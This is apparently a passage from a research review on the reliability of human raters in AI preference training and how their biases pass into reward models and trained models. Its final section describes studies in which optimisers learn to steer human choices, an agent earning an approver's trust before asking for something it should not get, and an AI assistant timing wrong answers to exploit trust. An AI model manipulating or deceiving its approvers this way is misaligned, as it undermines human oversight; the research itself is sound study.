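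People reviewing AI text can catch most planted errors under some conditions. In the second round, 34 volunteers used a purpose-built app in which about one item in ten contained a deliberate error. Reviewers caught 80 per cent of these errors, though only 20 people contributed to that figure. By comparison, Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. The app alerted reviewers as soon as they missed an error, and errors were common enough to be worth looking for. Either may have helped, but the two tasks were too different to show which mattered.

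### Choices that people do not remember

Raters who compare answers can't approve everything, so researchers need other ways to find out how carefully they choose. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used a method from psychology. In earlier experiments, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness".

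Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each read 20 prompts from a public set of preference labels, with two AI answers side by side, and chose the better answer. For half of the pairs, they then had to explain their choice in writing. For four of these pairs, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice. The answer they had actually chosen was no longer on the screen.

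Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. Wu used language models to classify each written explanation by which answer it fitted, and checked the results by hand.

| What the explanation fitted | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Participant noticed the swap | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer they had chosen | 69 | Praises details about Columbus that only the chosen answer contained |
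| The answer now on the screen | 42 | Praises "a clear list of steps" that only the rejected answer contained |
| Neither in particular | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

One participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by connecting the name with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised that answer as "specific and accurate".

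These results don't mean that 91 per cent of preference labels are wrong, because in real rating work nobody swaps the answers after the click, and the label records the first choice. Participants also had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had preferred, without seeing both, so a rater could choose well and then forget the wording.

Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so at least some of those who stayed silent had noticed. They may have assumed that the website had a fault, or not wanted to cause trouble. In 69 cases the explanation still fitted the original choice, which suggests that some preference had survived.

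Habit is an unlikely explanation, because 20 varied pairs give participants little opportunity to form one. Satisficing fits better, especially where participants justified their choice with comments such as "Good response. I like it". Weak or absent preferences would also fit, because a rater with no real preference between two answers has little reason to notice when they change places. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, and chance would give 50. The dataset's own researchers and raters had agreed 63 per cent of the time, so many of the pairs must be hard to tell apart.

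### Raters who disagree with themselves

Researchers can also look for absent preferences by having someone judge the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found repeated judgments in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies out of 100. One person gave the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

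The researchers examined 44 cases in which one person gave the same reply from the same model two scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference, because nobody could have strong views about a greeting. They attributed another 14 to preferences people made up on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. In four cases the person seemed confused or inattentive, and in one they seemed to have genuine but unsettled views.

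This classification is partly guesswork, since the researchers couldn't ask the raters what they were thinking. They also selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases can't show how common inconsistency is. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical items, 20 per cent had scores at least 15 points apart. In a far larger pool of pairs, reported in an appendix, the figure was about 55 per cent, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are included.

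People may also look less reliable when they score answers out of 100 than when they choose between two. Someone who scores more generously on Tuesday than on Monday might still prefer the same answer on both days.

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result comes from another dataset, and from a different measure of inconsistency. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests that someone might make to an AI system. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

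Inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance for the same number of that rater's scores picked at random

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests. Raters with ratios above the median gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than those below it. The researchers conclude that unstable judgments make the combined ratings too permissive, and report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests.

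However, the ratio compares scores for different requests, not repeated scores for the same one. Suppose a theme contains five requests that range from mild to horrifying. One rater gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, a variance of 800. Another gives them 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95, a variance of 10. If random sets of five have a variance of 1,000 for both raters, their ratios are 0.8 and 0.01, so the first rater counts as far less consistent, even though she may be the only one who noticed how much the requests differed.

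The requests did differ in how harmful they were. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and drew the final 150 from all levels. A high ratio might therefore mean either that a rater has no stable opinion or that she is paying close attention.

The 18.6 per cent figure probably combines two comparisons. For each of 150 requests, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether the request was harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. Together these make 28 out of 150, or just under 19 per cent. If so, removing the less consistent raters by itself flips about 11 per cent of verdicts.

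Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, where changing one vote can easily flip the verdict. Using a random half of the raters might therefore have flipped some verdicts too. Without that comparison, we can't say how much inconsistency matters.

A better measure in the same paper compares ratings of requests that mean nearly the same thing. Across three such pairs, 17 per cent of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request to manipulate the reactor and suppress its automatic shutdown. The two wordings averaged 80 and 65 across all raters, so people may have thought the first was somewhat worse, but that could hardly explain a difference of 100 points. It looks more like a slip, or a rating given without a settled opinion.

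None of this inconsistency is good evidence of habit. A rater who always chooses the longer answer would pass a repeat test, because she would choose it again when she saw the same pair a week later. A careful rater who finds the two answers equally good would often fail. Repeat tests can detect random answers, but they can't distinguish a considered opinion from a habit.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled sentences from research papers, including 80 hidden repeats. One gave the same label again to 61 of the repeats (76 per cent) and the other to 67 (84 per cent). One of the two labelled more sentences "annoying" in the second batch, done on a different day, but neither drifted much within a batch. The sentences came in random order, so differences between earlier and later sentences shouldn't have hidden any drift. The labels show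 no sign of a steady decline, though two people are too few to say much about raters in general.

### What speed can tell an employer

Raters in research projects often take several minutes over a comparison. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long answers to a difficult question. Those who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took only 36 seconds more. Seven people who compared 60 pairs of stories for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) took a median of 5.2 minutes per pair. A five-minute limit would cut many of these judgments short.

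Speed is a poor guide to care, however. The story raters' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept one unusually fast rater because that person had long experience of reading quickly and worked at a steady pace. A time limit or an automatic filter might have flagged them as careless.

Fast answers might instead show that a rater has a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested this by using response times to help train a reward model, and found that they carried little information in its dataset. Comparing response times only within each rater made almost no difference, and neither did adjusting for the length of the answers. Quick choices may come both from raters who find the better answer obvious and from raters who barely read either answer, and response times can't distinguish the two groups.

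Time matters a little more when people correct AI suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. Once the researchers controlled for experimental conditions and differences between people, those who spent longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also changed more suggestions that had been right. The researchers didn't assign people to work slowly or quickly, so more conscientious people may have taken longer.

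People who label the same kind of item for weeks speed up. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of tweets in several batches, and the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds during training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Agreement between them held steady during the largest increase in speed and fell most sharply later, when their speed had already levelled off. This suggests that haste was not ruining their judgment.

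The labellers also began to give the same label more often in a row, as someone might who was repeating the last response out of habit. But the tweets themselves could have produced longer runs. If a label is right for a share p of the tweets, and the tweets come in random order, its average run length is

1 / (1 − p)

If p rises from one half to two thirds, the average run grows from two tweets to three, even when every label is correct. We could attribute longer runs to the labellers only if we knew that the mix of tweets hadn't changed.

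### Choosing by position

A preference for one side of the screen looks more like a laboratory habit, because it can be tied to a single key or movement. It is also easy to detect, since designers can randomise which side the better answer appears on. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) analysed 8,000 judgments by 346 online workers about which of two texts was harder to read. Its method flagged only six workers for favouring one side, but the 346 workers averaged only about 23 comparisons each, so a slight preference would have been hard to find.

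Some workers in the paper's image comparisons were much more extreme. One chose the left side 96 times and never the right. The worker was almost certainly not comparing the images, but the totals don't show why. The worker may have decided at the start to click left every time, which would be satisficing, or may have begun with balanced choices and drifted to the left, which would make a habit more plausible.

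An option's position can sway even people who have had no practice. Wu describes an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Reviewers for *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025) likewise tended to select astronomical images that were closer to the reference image on the page. So if raters favour the left-hand answer, repetition may not be the cause, and their employer can check this by looking at their first day's work.

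None of these studies ran an outcome devaluation test or a remapping test on working raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for changes within each rater over time, but haven't measured any. The study of tweet labellers comes closest to what a test of habit needs, because it followed the same people through many batches. But we can't tell from their labels whether the old responses would have survived a change in the rules.

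## How a rater's bias passes into a trained model

If some raters favour longer answers out of habit, the effect on an AI system depends on how training uses their labels. Developers collect far more labels than any one person produces, so a few raters' habits might average out, but training might also amplify them.

### Why more labels may not help

A rater who misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button is about as likely to help the longer answer as the shorter one, so these errors tend to cancel out. If raters have no preference between two kinds of answer, the share of N independent labels favouring one kind will typically differ from 50 per cent by about 0.5/√N, which is 5 percentage points with 100 labels and half a point with 10,000.

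Now suppose something pushes some of the labels in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write p₀ for the chance that a rater chooses a given answer without this influence, δ for the change it causes, and f for the fraction of labels it affects. The average preference in the data is then

(1 − f) · p₀ + f · (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

The average shift caused by a rater's bias doesn't depend on the number of labels. If the bias affects a fifth of the labels and adds 15 percentage points to one answer's chance of being chosen, the average chance rises by 3 points, from 0.50 to 0.53. Random errors would easily hide this shift in 100 labels but not in 10,000, where the reward model would learn it as it would any real preference.

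Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a set of guidelines may make similar errors at similar times. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters are divided into groups of 200 and give one label each. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 1,000 labels contain about as much information as 48 independent ones. This correlation doesn't change fδ, but makes it harder to measure.

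They hypothesise that emotional strain could lead raters to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They have no data from raters, and their values for f and δ are made up. But the algebra is the same whatever causes the shift, so it also applies to habit.

Raters' habits add up only if they favour the same feature of the output. A rater who always clicks on the left adds only noise if the software randomises the sides, and raters who favour long answers would offset those who favour short ones. Raters could plausibly develop the same habit if they all rate similar material. On the value-free account of habit described earlier, raters who correctly choose the longer answer in 70 of every 100 pairs would all come to favour longer answers.

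### How training enlarges a small shift

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference in score between two answers equals the log-odds of the preference, so the shift changes it by

Δr = ln(p̄ / (1 − p̄)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

where p̄ is p₀ + fδ. Moving from 0.50 to 0.53 gives a Δr of about 0.12. In the ideal case, policy training then multiplies the odds of the favoured answer against its rival by

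exp(Δr / λ)

where λ is again the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model.

If the starting model writes both answers equally often and λ is 1, the trained model writes the favoured answer 53 per cent of the time, as often as raters chose it. That rises to 56 per cent with λ at 0.5 and 77 per cent with λ at 0.1. In this example, training enlarges the bias only if λ is below 1, and does so severely when the penalty is weak.

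These formulas assume that the reward model fits the preference exactly and that policy training reaches the optimum. In practice, reward models fit many thousands of pairs at once, and developers stop training before the optimum. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge, the actual size of the effect can only be found by measuring it.

### An illustration with a habitual rater

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose raters pick the longer answer by habit on a share h of items and judge by quality on the rest. Let q be the longer answer's lead in quality, measured in log-odds, so that someone who judged only by quality would choose it with probability σ(q). Then

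P(longer answer chosen) = h + (1 − h) · σ(q)

With h at 0.2, a rater picks the longer of two equally good answers 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 per cent of the time. The reward model then scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With λ at 0.1, the policy's odds of writing the longer answer rise about 58-fold. A model that wrote the longer answer 10 per cent of the time before training would write it more than 86 per cent of the time afterwards.

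Longer answers can also win when they are worse. At the same h, a longer answer that is worse by 0.51 log-odds wins half the time, whereas someone judging by quality alone would choose it only 37.5 per cent of the time.

| Share chosen by habit (h) | Wins for the longer of two equal answers | Odds multiplied by, λ = 0.5 | Odds multiplied by, λ = 0.1 | Loss of quality at which the longer answer still wins half the time |
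|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.3 | 58 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 5.4 | 4,800 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 9 | 59,000 | No limit |

When h is 0.5, half the votes go to the longer answer regardless of its quality, so it can't lose more often than it wins, even if it is much worse.

The example assumes that a habitual choice ignores quality altogether, so the habit helps the worst long answers most. With h at 0.2, even a terrible long answer gets a fifth of the votes, so its fitted reward can never be more than 1.39 below its rival's. Wagner and colleagues fitted a milder rule to practised sequences. Under that rule, the habit would give longer answers a fixed bonus, and raters would still nearly always reject an obviously terrible long answer. Nobody has estimated h for working raters.

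### Random errors in the labels

Reward models cope well with random labeling errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some training labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The reward model scored 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.757 with half random, and 0.532, close to chance, with all of them random.

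Methods designed for noisy labels can fail when the errors depend on the length of the answer. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared random label flips with flips that favoured shorter answers, using methods that train a language model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. One of these methods, which explicitly allows for noise, did worse than the standard method when 20 per cent or more of the labels were flipped according to length.

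Wu, who ran the experiment in which people failed to notice swapped answers, also studied how label errors affect reward models. Wu took about 160,000 public comparisons, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of them, and trained two kinds of reward model on the data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, meaning how often it scores the better answer higher. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong and by 4.5 points when 30 per cent were. The average difference in score between better and worse answers shrank much faster. By Wu's estimate, it halved when 16 per cent of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger one.

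Randomly swapping some labels pulls every preference towards 50 per cent without changing which answer wins. If raters choose A over B 80 per cent of the time and a fifth of the labels are then swapped, A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent. The fitted reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher. In policy training, a smaller gap has much the same effect as a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the model learns less from its raters. A bias that raters share can do more harm, because it can make the wrong answer score higher.

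Wu also found that reversing the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the clearest difference in score left the reward model largely intact, while reversing those on the 30 per cent with the smallest difference nearly destroyed it. After the second reversal, the smaller model disagreed with its cleanly trained counterpart on 40 per cent of test pairs, compared with 23 per cent after the first. If habit sways raters most when two answers are close, as Wagner and colleagues' rule implies, its errors would fall on the pairs with the smallest difference. But Wu reversed every label in the group, which is a far more drastic change than a habit that turns a 50-50 choice into 60-40.

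To test how this damage would affect a model's outputs, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model picked its highest-scoring answer from progressively larger sets, and a reward model trained on clean labels then scored the pick. Choosing from more answers improved the result when the first reward model's training labels were clean, but not when half of them had been swapped, even though the damaged model's own scores kept rising. A developer watching only those scores would have thought training was going well. Because the final scores also came from a reward model, the experiment measures departure from the original labels, not from true quality.

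One of Wu's results is awkward for the argument from habit. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.29 with 30 per cent of the labels swapped. When half the labels are swapped at random, they contain no information about length or anything else, yet the reward model still tended to rank longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Some of its bias towards length must therefore have come from the model or its training procedure rather than from the raters' choices.

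### Surface cues in reward models

Preferences for surface cues are common even in good reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong ones in *One Bias After Another* and found that problems with length, overconfidence and agreement with the user persisted despite earlier attempts to fix them. But we can infer little about raters from a reward model's preferences until we compare them with the raters' own.

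Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made this comparison for five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers into pairs that differed mainly in one cue. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue.

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1 per cent of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7 per cent. For jargon, the figures were 47.5 and 20.9 per cent. People could also declare a tie, which may exaggerate these differences. The reward models favoured the version with a list in 89.5 per cent of pairs, and people favoured it about as often.

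Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train these reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list or similar structure, the labels favoured the structured answer 65.5 per cent of the time. In the formula above, an h of 0.31 would produce the same figure for equally good answers, but so would raters who find lists easier to read. A real preference is the simpler explanation, because the people who judged the rewritten answers also liked lists, and they had no time to form a habit in that study, where each could judge at most three pairs.

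Length shows a different pattern. The correlation between length and preference was slightly negative among people, at −0.09, and similarly weak in the training data, but it was 0.67 for the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues think reward models magnify faint patterns in their training data. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the faint pattern for length was in the opposite direction. The result does fit Wu's finding that reward models can score longer responses higher without learning to do so from labels. A developer who saw only the finished reward model might wrongly blame the raters for this bias.

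*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a search for features that nobody had thought to test. A language model compared answers with high and low rewards and suggested features that might explain the difference. Other models rewrote answers with and without each feature. The search kept features that raised the reward but that an AI judge rated unfavorably, then tried variations on them. Of 17 candidates found in a leading reward model, 10 passed the final test on new prompts.

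One of the 10 was putting three spaces between words. Raters are very unlikely to habitually choose badly spaced text, so this looks like an error in the reward model. Wang and colleagues also tested invented details in answers about events that never happened. These details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, although the AI judge preferred the version containing them in only about 16 per cent of comparisons. The study has no data on raters, but they could be partly responsible for this result, because someone with five minutes and no way to check might well prefer the more detailed answer.

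Some of these biases may never reach the trained model. A starting model almost never puts three spaces between words, so even a 58-fold increase leaves the odds tiny, and training seldom produces such an answer for the reward model to reward. This is not true of length and headings, which ordinary models already vary from one answer to the next.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users that they are right when they are not. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when biased labels would make a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user states something false, and compare answers that agree with answers that correct the mistake. Their measure of bias is

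B = average of ln(P(agreeing answer chosen) / P(correcting answer chosen))

over all pairs that contain one answer of each kind. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the average reward for agreement exceeds the average reward for correction exactly when B is above zero. Gentle policy training then makes the model more sycophantic. Under stronger training, the very highest-scoring answers start to matter more than the averages and can reverse the direction.

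B can be negative even if raters usually choose agreement. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. They choose agreement 54 per cent of the time overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Correction therefore gets the higher average reward, because the raters' strong objections in the few dangerous cases outweigh their mild preference for agreement in the rest.

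A habit of choosing the agreeing answer regardless of quality would weaken those objections. If the same raters did this on a fifth of items, their 60 per cent would become 68 per cent and their 1 per cent would become about 21 per cent. B would rise to about 0.54, and training would start to favour agreement. This example is also invented, but it shows that a modest habit could change the direction of training by hiding the few cases in which raters felt strongly.

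Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models. For each prompt in which the user was mistaken, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement received the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, and correction did on the rest.

Next, a language model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. Choosing from more answers produced more sycophancy on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less where it favoured correction. This is good evidence that optimisation follows the reward model's bias in both directions. The experiment doesn't trace the bias to particular raters, because it started with reward models that were already trained.

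According to Shapira and colleagues, earlier work by Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. Raters may find such answers kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If the bias comes from habit, it should grow with practice, whoever wrote the prompt.

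### Penalising one cue can strengthen another

Developers who know about a bias can try to subtract it from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this with length in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model and deducted points from its reward for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. They compared two penalty strengths with no penalty.

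At its strongest, the penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Training without the penalty had left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the changes.

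Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages cautious qualifications because they take up space, so training pushes the model towards answers that sound certain. Shorter answers may also leave the model less room to reason, which could explain part of the fall in accuracy even without any preference for confidence. In either case, the developers would have made the model worse by fixing the bias they were measuring.

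Checking the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers may not reveal this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a check can give identical results whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it to another cue or gone too far. Policy training changes which answers the model writes, and the fixed set doesn't show how the reward model will score the new ones. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had gone without another growing in its place.

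Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on examples in which long, vague or jargon-filled answers lost, and the preference for longer versions fell from 60.1 to 45.2 per cent. They measured this on prepared pairs, not on the answers of a model trained with the new reward, so it is unclear whether the remedy would carry over to such a model. If raters had several habits, correcting for one could leave a trained model to exploit the others, such as a preference for answers with headings.

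### Whether the bias comes from habit

The fourth premise of the argument from habit, that optimisation finds surface cues, has good support. But the same evidence may also have explanations other than habit. Readers may really like lists, and reward models may favour length or odd spacing because of their own errors. Sycophancy may come from kindness or shared mistakes that raters already had when they started the job. None of these studies compared labels from new and practised raters, as they would have to do to show that habit is the cause.

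A company with its own raters could test whether their experience on the job changes how much a reward model trained on their labels favours length. It would need pairs of equally good answers that differ in length. The same raters would label some pairs in their first week and others a few months later. The company could then train one reward model on each batch and compare how much the two favour length. A third reward model, trained on the same answers with scrambled labels, would show how much of that preference arises without the raters' influence.

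A smaller shift takes more labels to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in how often raters choose the longer answer, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the company would need about 390 independent labels from each period. Detecting a rise from 50 to 53 per cent would take about 4,400 from each. In practice the company would need more, because labels from the same person are not independent.

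An increase would show that the raters had changed, but the reason might be that they had decided longer answers are better. To rule that out, the company would still need to run the new-guideline test described earlier.

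## Whether a system can learn and steer people's habitual responses

If raters favour headings, training on their ratings can fill a model's answers with headings, even though nothing in the training process has learned what those raters are like. It would be more worrying if a system learned how people respond and adjusted its behaviour accordingly. "Exploitation" can mean at least three different processes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

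The simplest process is selection, in which training makes whatever raters reward more common. The system needs no information about any rater. In adaptation, the system also responds to the particular person it is dealing with. An agent might word its requests differently for a programmer who approves everything. The third process is reward-seeking, in which a system represents its grader (whoever or whatever scores its work) and acts on what it expects the grader to reward. A reward-seeking system could change its behaviour as soon as it learned that the grader's tastes had changed, whereas selection would need another round of training.

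### A network trained against human choices

The clearest evidence that a machine can learn to steer people's repeated choices comes from a psychology experiment with no language model in it. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, first fitted a recurrent neural network to records of people doing a task in its ordinary form. A recurrent network carries a running summary, x, from one trial to the next:

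x_t = f(x_(t−1), last choice, last reward, what is on the screen now)

P(next choice) = g(x_t)

The function f updates the summary, and g turns the summary into a probability for each possible choice. Training adjusts both functions to maximize the probability the network gives to the choices people actually made.

The researchers then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the adversary, to steer it. Training takes far more games than people could play, so the network stood in for them, much as a reward model stands in for raters. After training, the researchers tested the adversary on people recruited through Mechanical Turk.

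In the first task, people repeatedly chose one of two squares and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It tried to make the person choose a target square, picked in advance, as often as possible. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it couldn't simply make the target pay more. The 157 participants still chose the target 70 per cent of the time.

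The adversary managed this by controlling which rewards people saw. It tended to put a reward on the target when the network predicted that the person was about to choose it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. Some simulated players went back to the target after trying the other square once without a reward, so the adversary learned to place the other square's reward on the next trial, when they would miss it.

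Someone could come to prefer the target square without any habit. Suppose that she chooses it 70 times in 100 and finds 22 of its 25 rewards, and chooses the other square 30 times and finds only 4. She has found a reward on 31 per cent of her choices of the target and 13 per cent of her choices of the other square, so she would prefer the target even if she kept careful notes and thought hard about them.

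However, the adversary's success depended on how people learn. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, the model-free rule that stores a value for each action. In simulations, each adversary got the kind of learner it was trained against to choose the target about three quarters of the time. When the researchers swapped the adversaries, the figures fell to 55 and 58 per cent. A method tuned to one way of choosing can therefore work poorly on another. If practice changes how raters choose, a system tuned to new raters might have less influence over experienced ones, or the reverse.

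### Rare stop signals

The second of the three tasks is the closest to clicking "allow". People saw a symbol on each of 350 trials. They had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol, which happened on 315 trials (90 per cent), and hold back when they saw a rare one. Someone who approves an agent's requests has a similar job when the requests are mostly harmless, because clicking "allow" is nearly always right and she must stop herself from doing it for the exception.

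Here the adversary could control only the timing of the rare symbols, not their number. It also received no information about the person playing, so it had to find schedules that worked on people in general. It put more of the rare symbols towards the end, where earlier participants had made more mistakes on them, but kept them spread out because a cluster would have put people on alert.

The 139 people who faced these schedules averaged 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 among people who saw the symbols in random order. Even if all the extra errors fell on the 35 rare symbols, the error rate on those symbols rose by only about six percentage points.

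Several features of the experiment kept the effect small. The adversary couldn't alter the symbols, make the rare ones rarer or respond when a player began to make mistakes. Dezfouli and colleagues also excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, which may have removed some of the people whom the schedule affected most. An AI agent has much more freedom, because it also controls what it asks for and how it describes the request. But the researchers recruited the people who faced the adversary after those who supplied the random-order data, so part of the difference in results may come from differences between the two groups.

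The symbols were easy to tell apart, so a careful person with time to think would have made hardly any of these errors. The experiment shows that an optimiser can find and use lapses in an automatic response without information about their causes. Either tiring attention or a strengthening urge to press could produce more errors late in a session. Asia Times introduced research of this kind by saying that AI can find "vulnerabilities in human habits and behaviors", but Dezfouli and colleagues did not test for habit with outcome devaluation or remapping. Their participants also practised far less than Hardwick's, who kept pressing old keys after 4,000 trials of practice.

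### Ten rounds of trust

The third task was a trust game in which a person played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor received 20 units and could send some to the trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever she sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. If she sent 10 units and got 10 back out of the 30, each player ended the round with 20.

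One adversary was designed to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once investors trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Another adversary was designed to make the two players' total earnings equal. It produced a smaller gap than either the first adversary or the random trustee, which shows that the same technique can also steer people towards a fair result.

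The trust game differs from the stop-signal task because the investors were judging another player. Someone who sends more money after several fair repayments is drawing a reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence, and ten rounds leave little time to form a habit. An approver would face the nearest equivalent if an agent earned her trust with good work and then asked for something it shouldn't be given. More thought would protect her only if she could check that request.

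### Predicting who can be steered

The network in Dezfouli's experiments is hard to interpret. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues used much smaller networks, with four internal units, to describe what adversaries do to people's choices in the two-square and stop-signal tasks. They looked for fixed points, the levels of preference at which a network settles if the same event keeps happening.

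For repeated unrewarded choices of one square, the fixed point was −0.24 under ordinary rewards and +1.11 under the adversary. If these are log-odds of choosing that square again, the probabilities are about 44 and 75 per cent. People who have learned that the square pays only now and then, and that the other one seems worse, have good reason to stay with it, so continuing to choose it after it stops paying may not be a habit, even though it looks like one.

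In the stop-signal task, the fixed point for the rare symbol moved from −2.81, strongly in favour of holding back, to +1.32, in favour of pressing. A fixed point describes what would happen if the same symbol kept coming. Rare symbols seldom come several times in a row, so the positive value doesn't mean that people pressed at most of them.

George and colleagues also report that a person's baseline behaviour predicts how susceptible they will be, with a correlation of −0.60. They classed 36 per cent of people as resistant, and these people had shown little preference at baseline. But if susceptibility means the change from baseline, measurement noise alone would produce a negative correlation, because anyone whose baseline came out low by chance would tend to score higher the next time. If the link is real, a company could use it to protect its raters, but a system could equally use it to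 pick out those who are easiest to steer.

### Learning when people will believe an AI

Other researchers have trained systems on people's responses to AI advice, which is closer to what raters do. For *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) had 25 teams of three students play 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. After each question, the students divided influence points among themselves and the assistant, and the team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75 per cent of the time. An algorithm then used a model of how the team's trust would change to decide when the assistant should give a wrong answer.

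The attack harmed the teams whether the algorithm predicted their trust with a neural network or a simpler psychological model, though the neural-network version posed the greater risk. The students gave fewer points to the assistant's answers as its failures accumulated, so the attack reduced the trust it relied on. They could adjust their trust because they saw the right answer after every round. Approvers usually don't get such feedback, since few people audit what their agents have done.

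In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin changed only the explanations that came with an AI's recommendations. They trained small networks to predict people's decisions in four tasks, such as guessing someone's income from a short profile, and the networks were right 65 to 79 per cent of the time. Li and Yin then adjusted the explanations until the networks predicted biased decisions. New participants who saw the adjusted explanations treated different groups less fairly, and generally noticed nothing odd. A rough model of people in general was therefore enough to sway their decisions. Each person made only 15 decisions with the AI, so the study doesn't show whether more practice would make people easier to sway.

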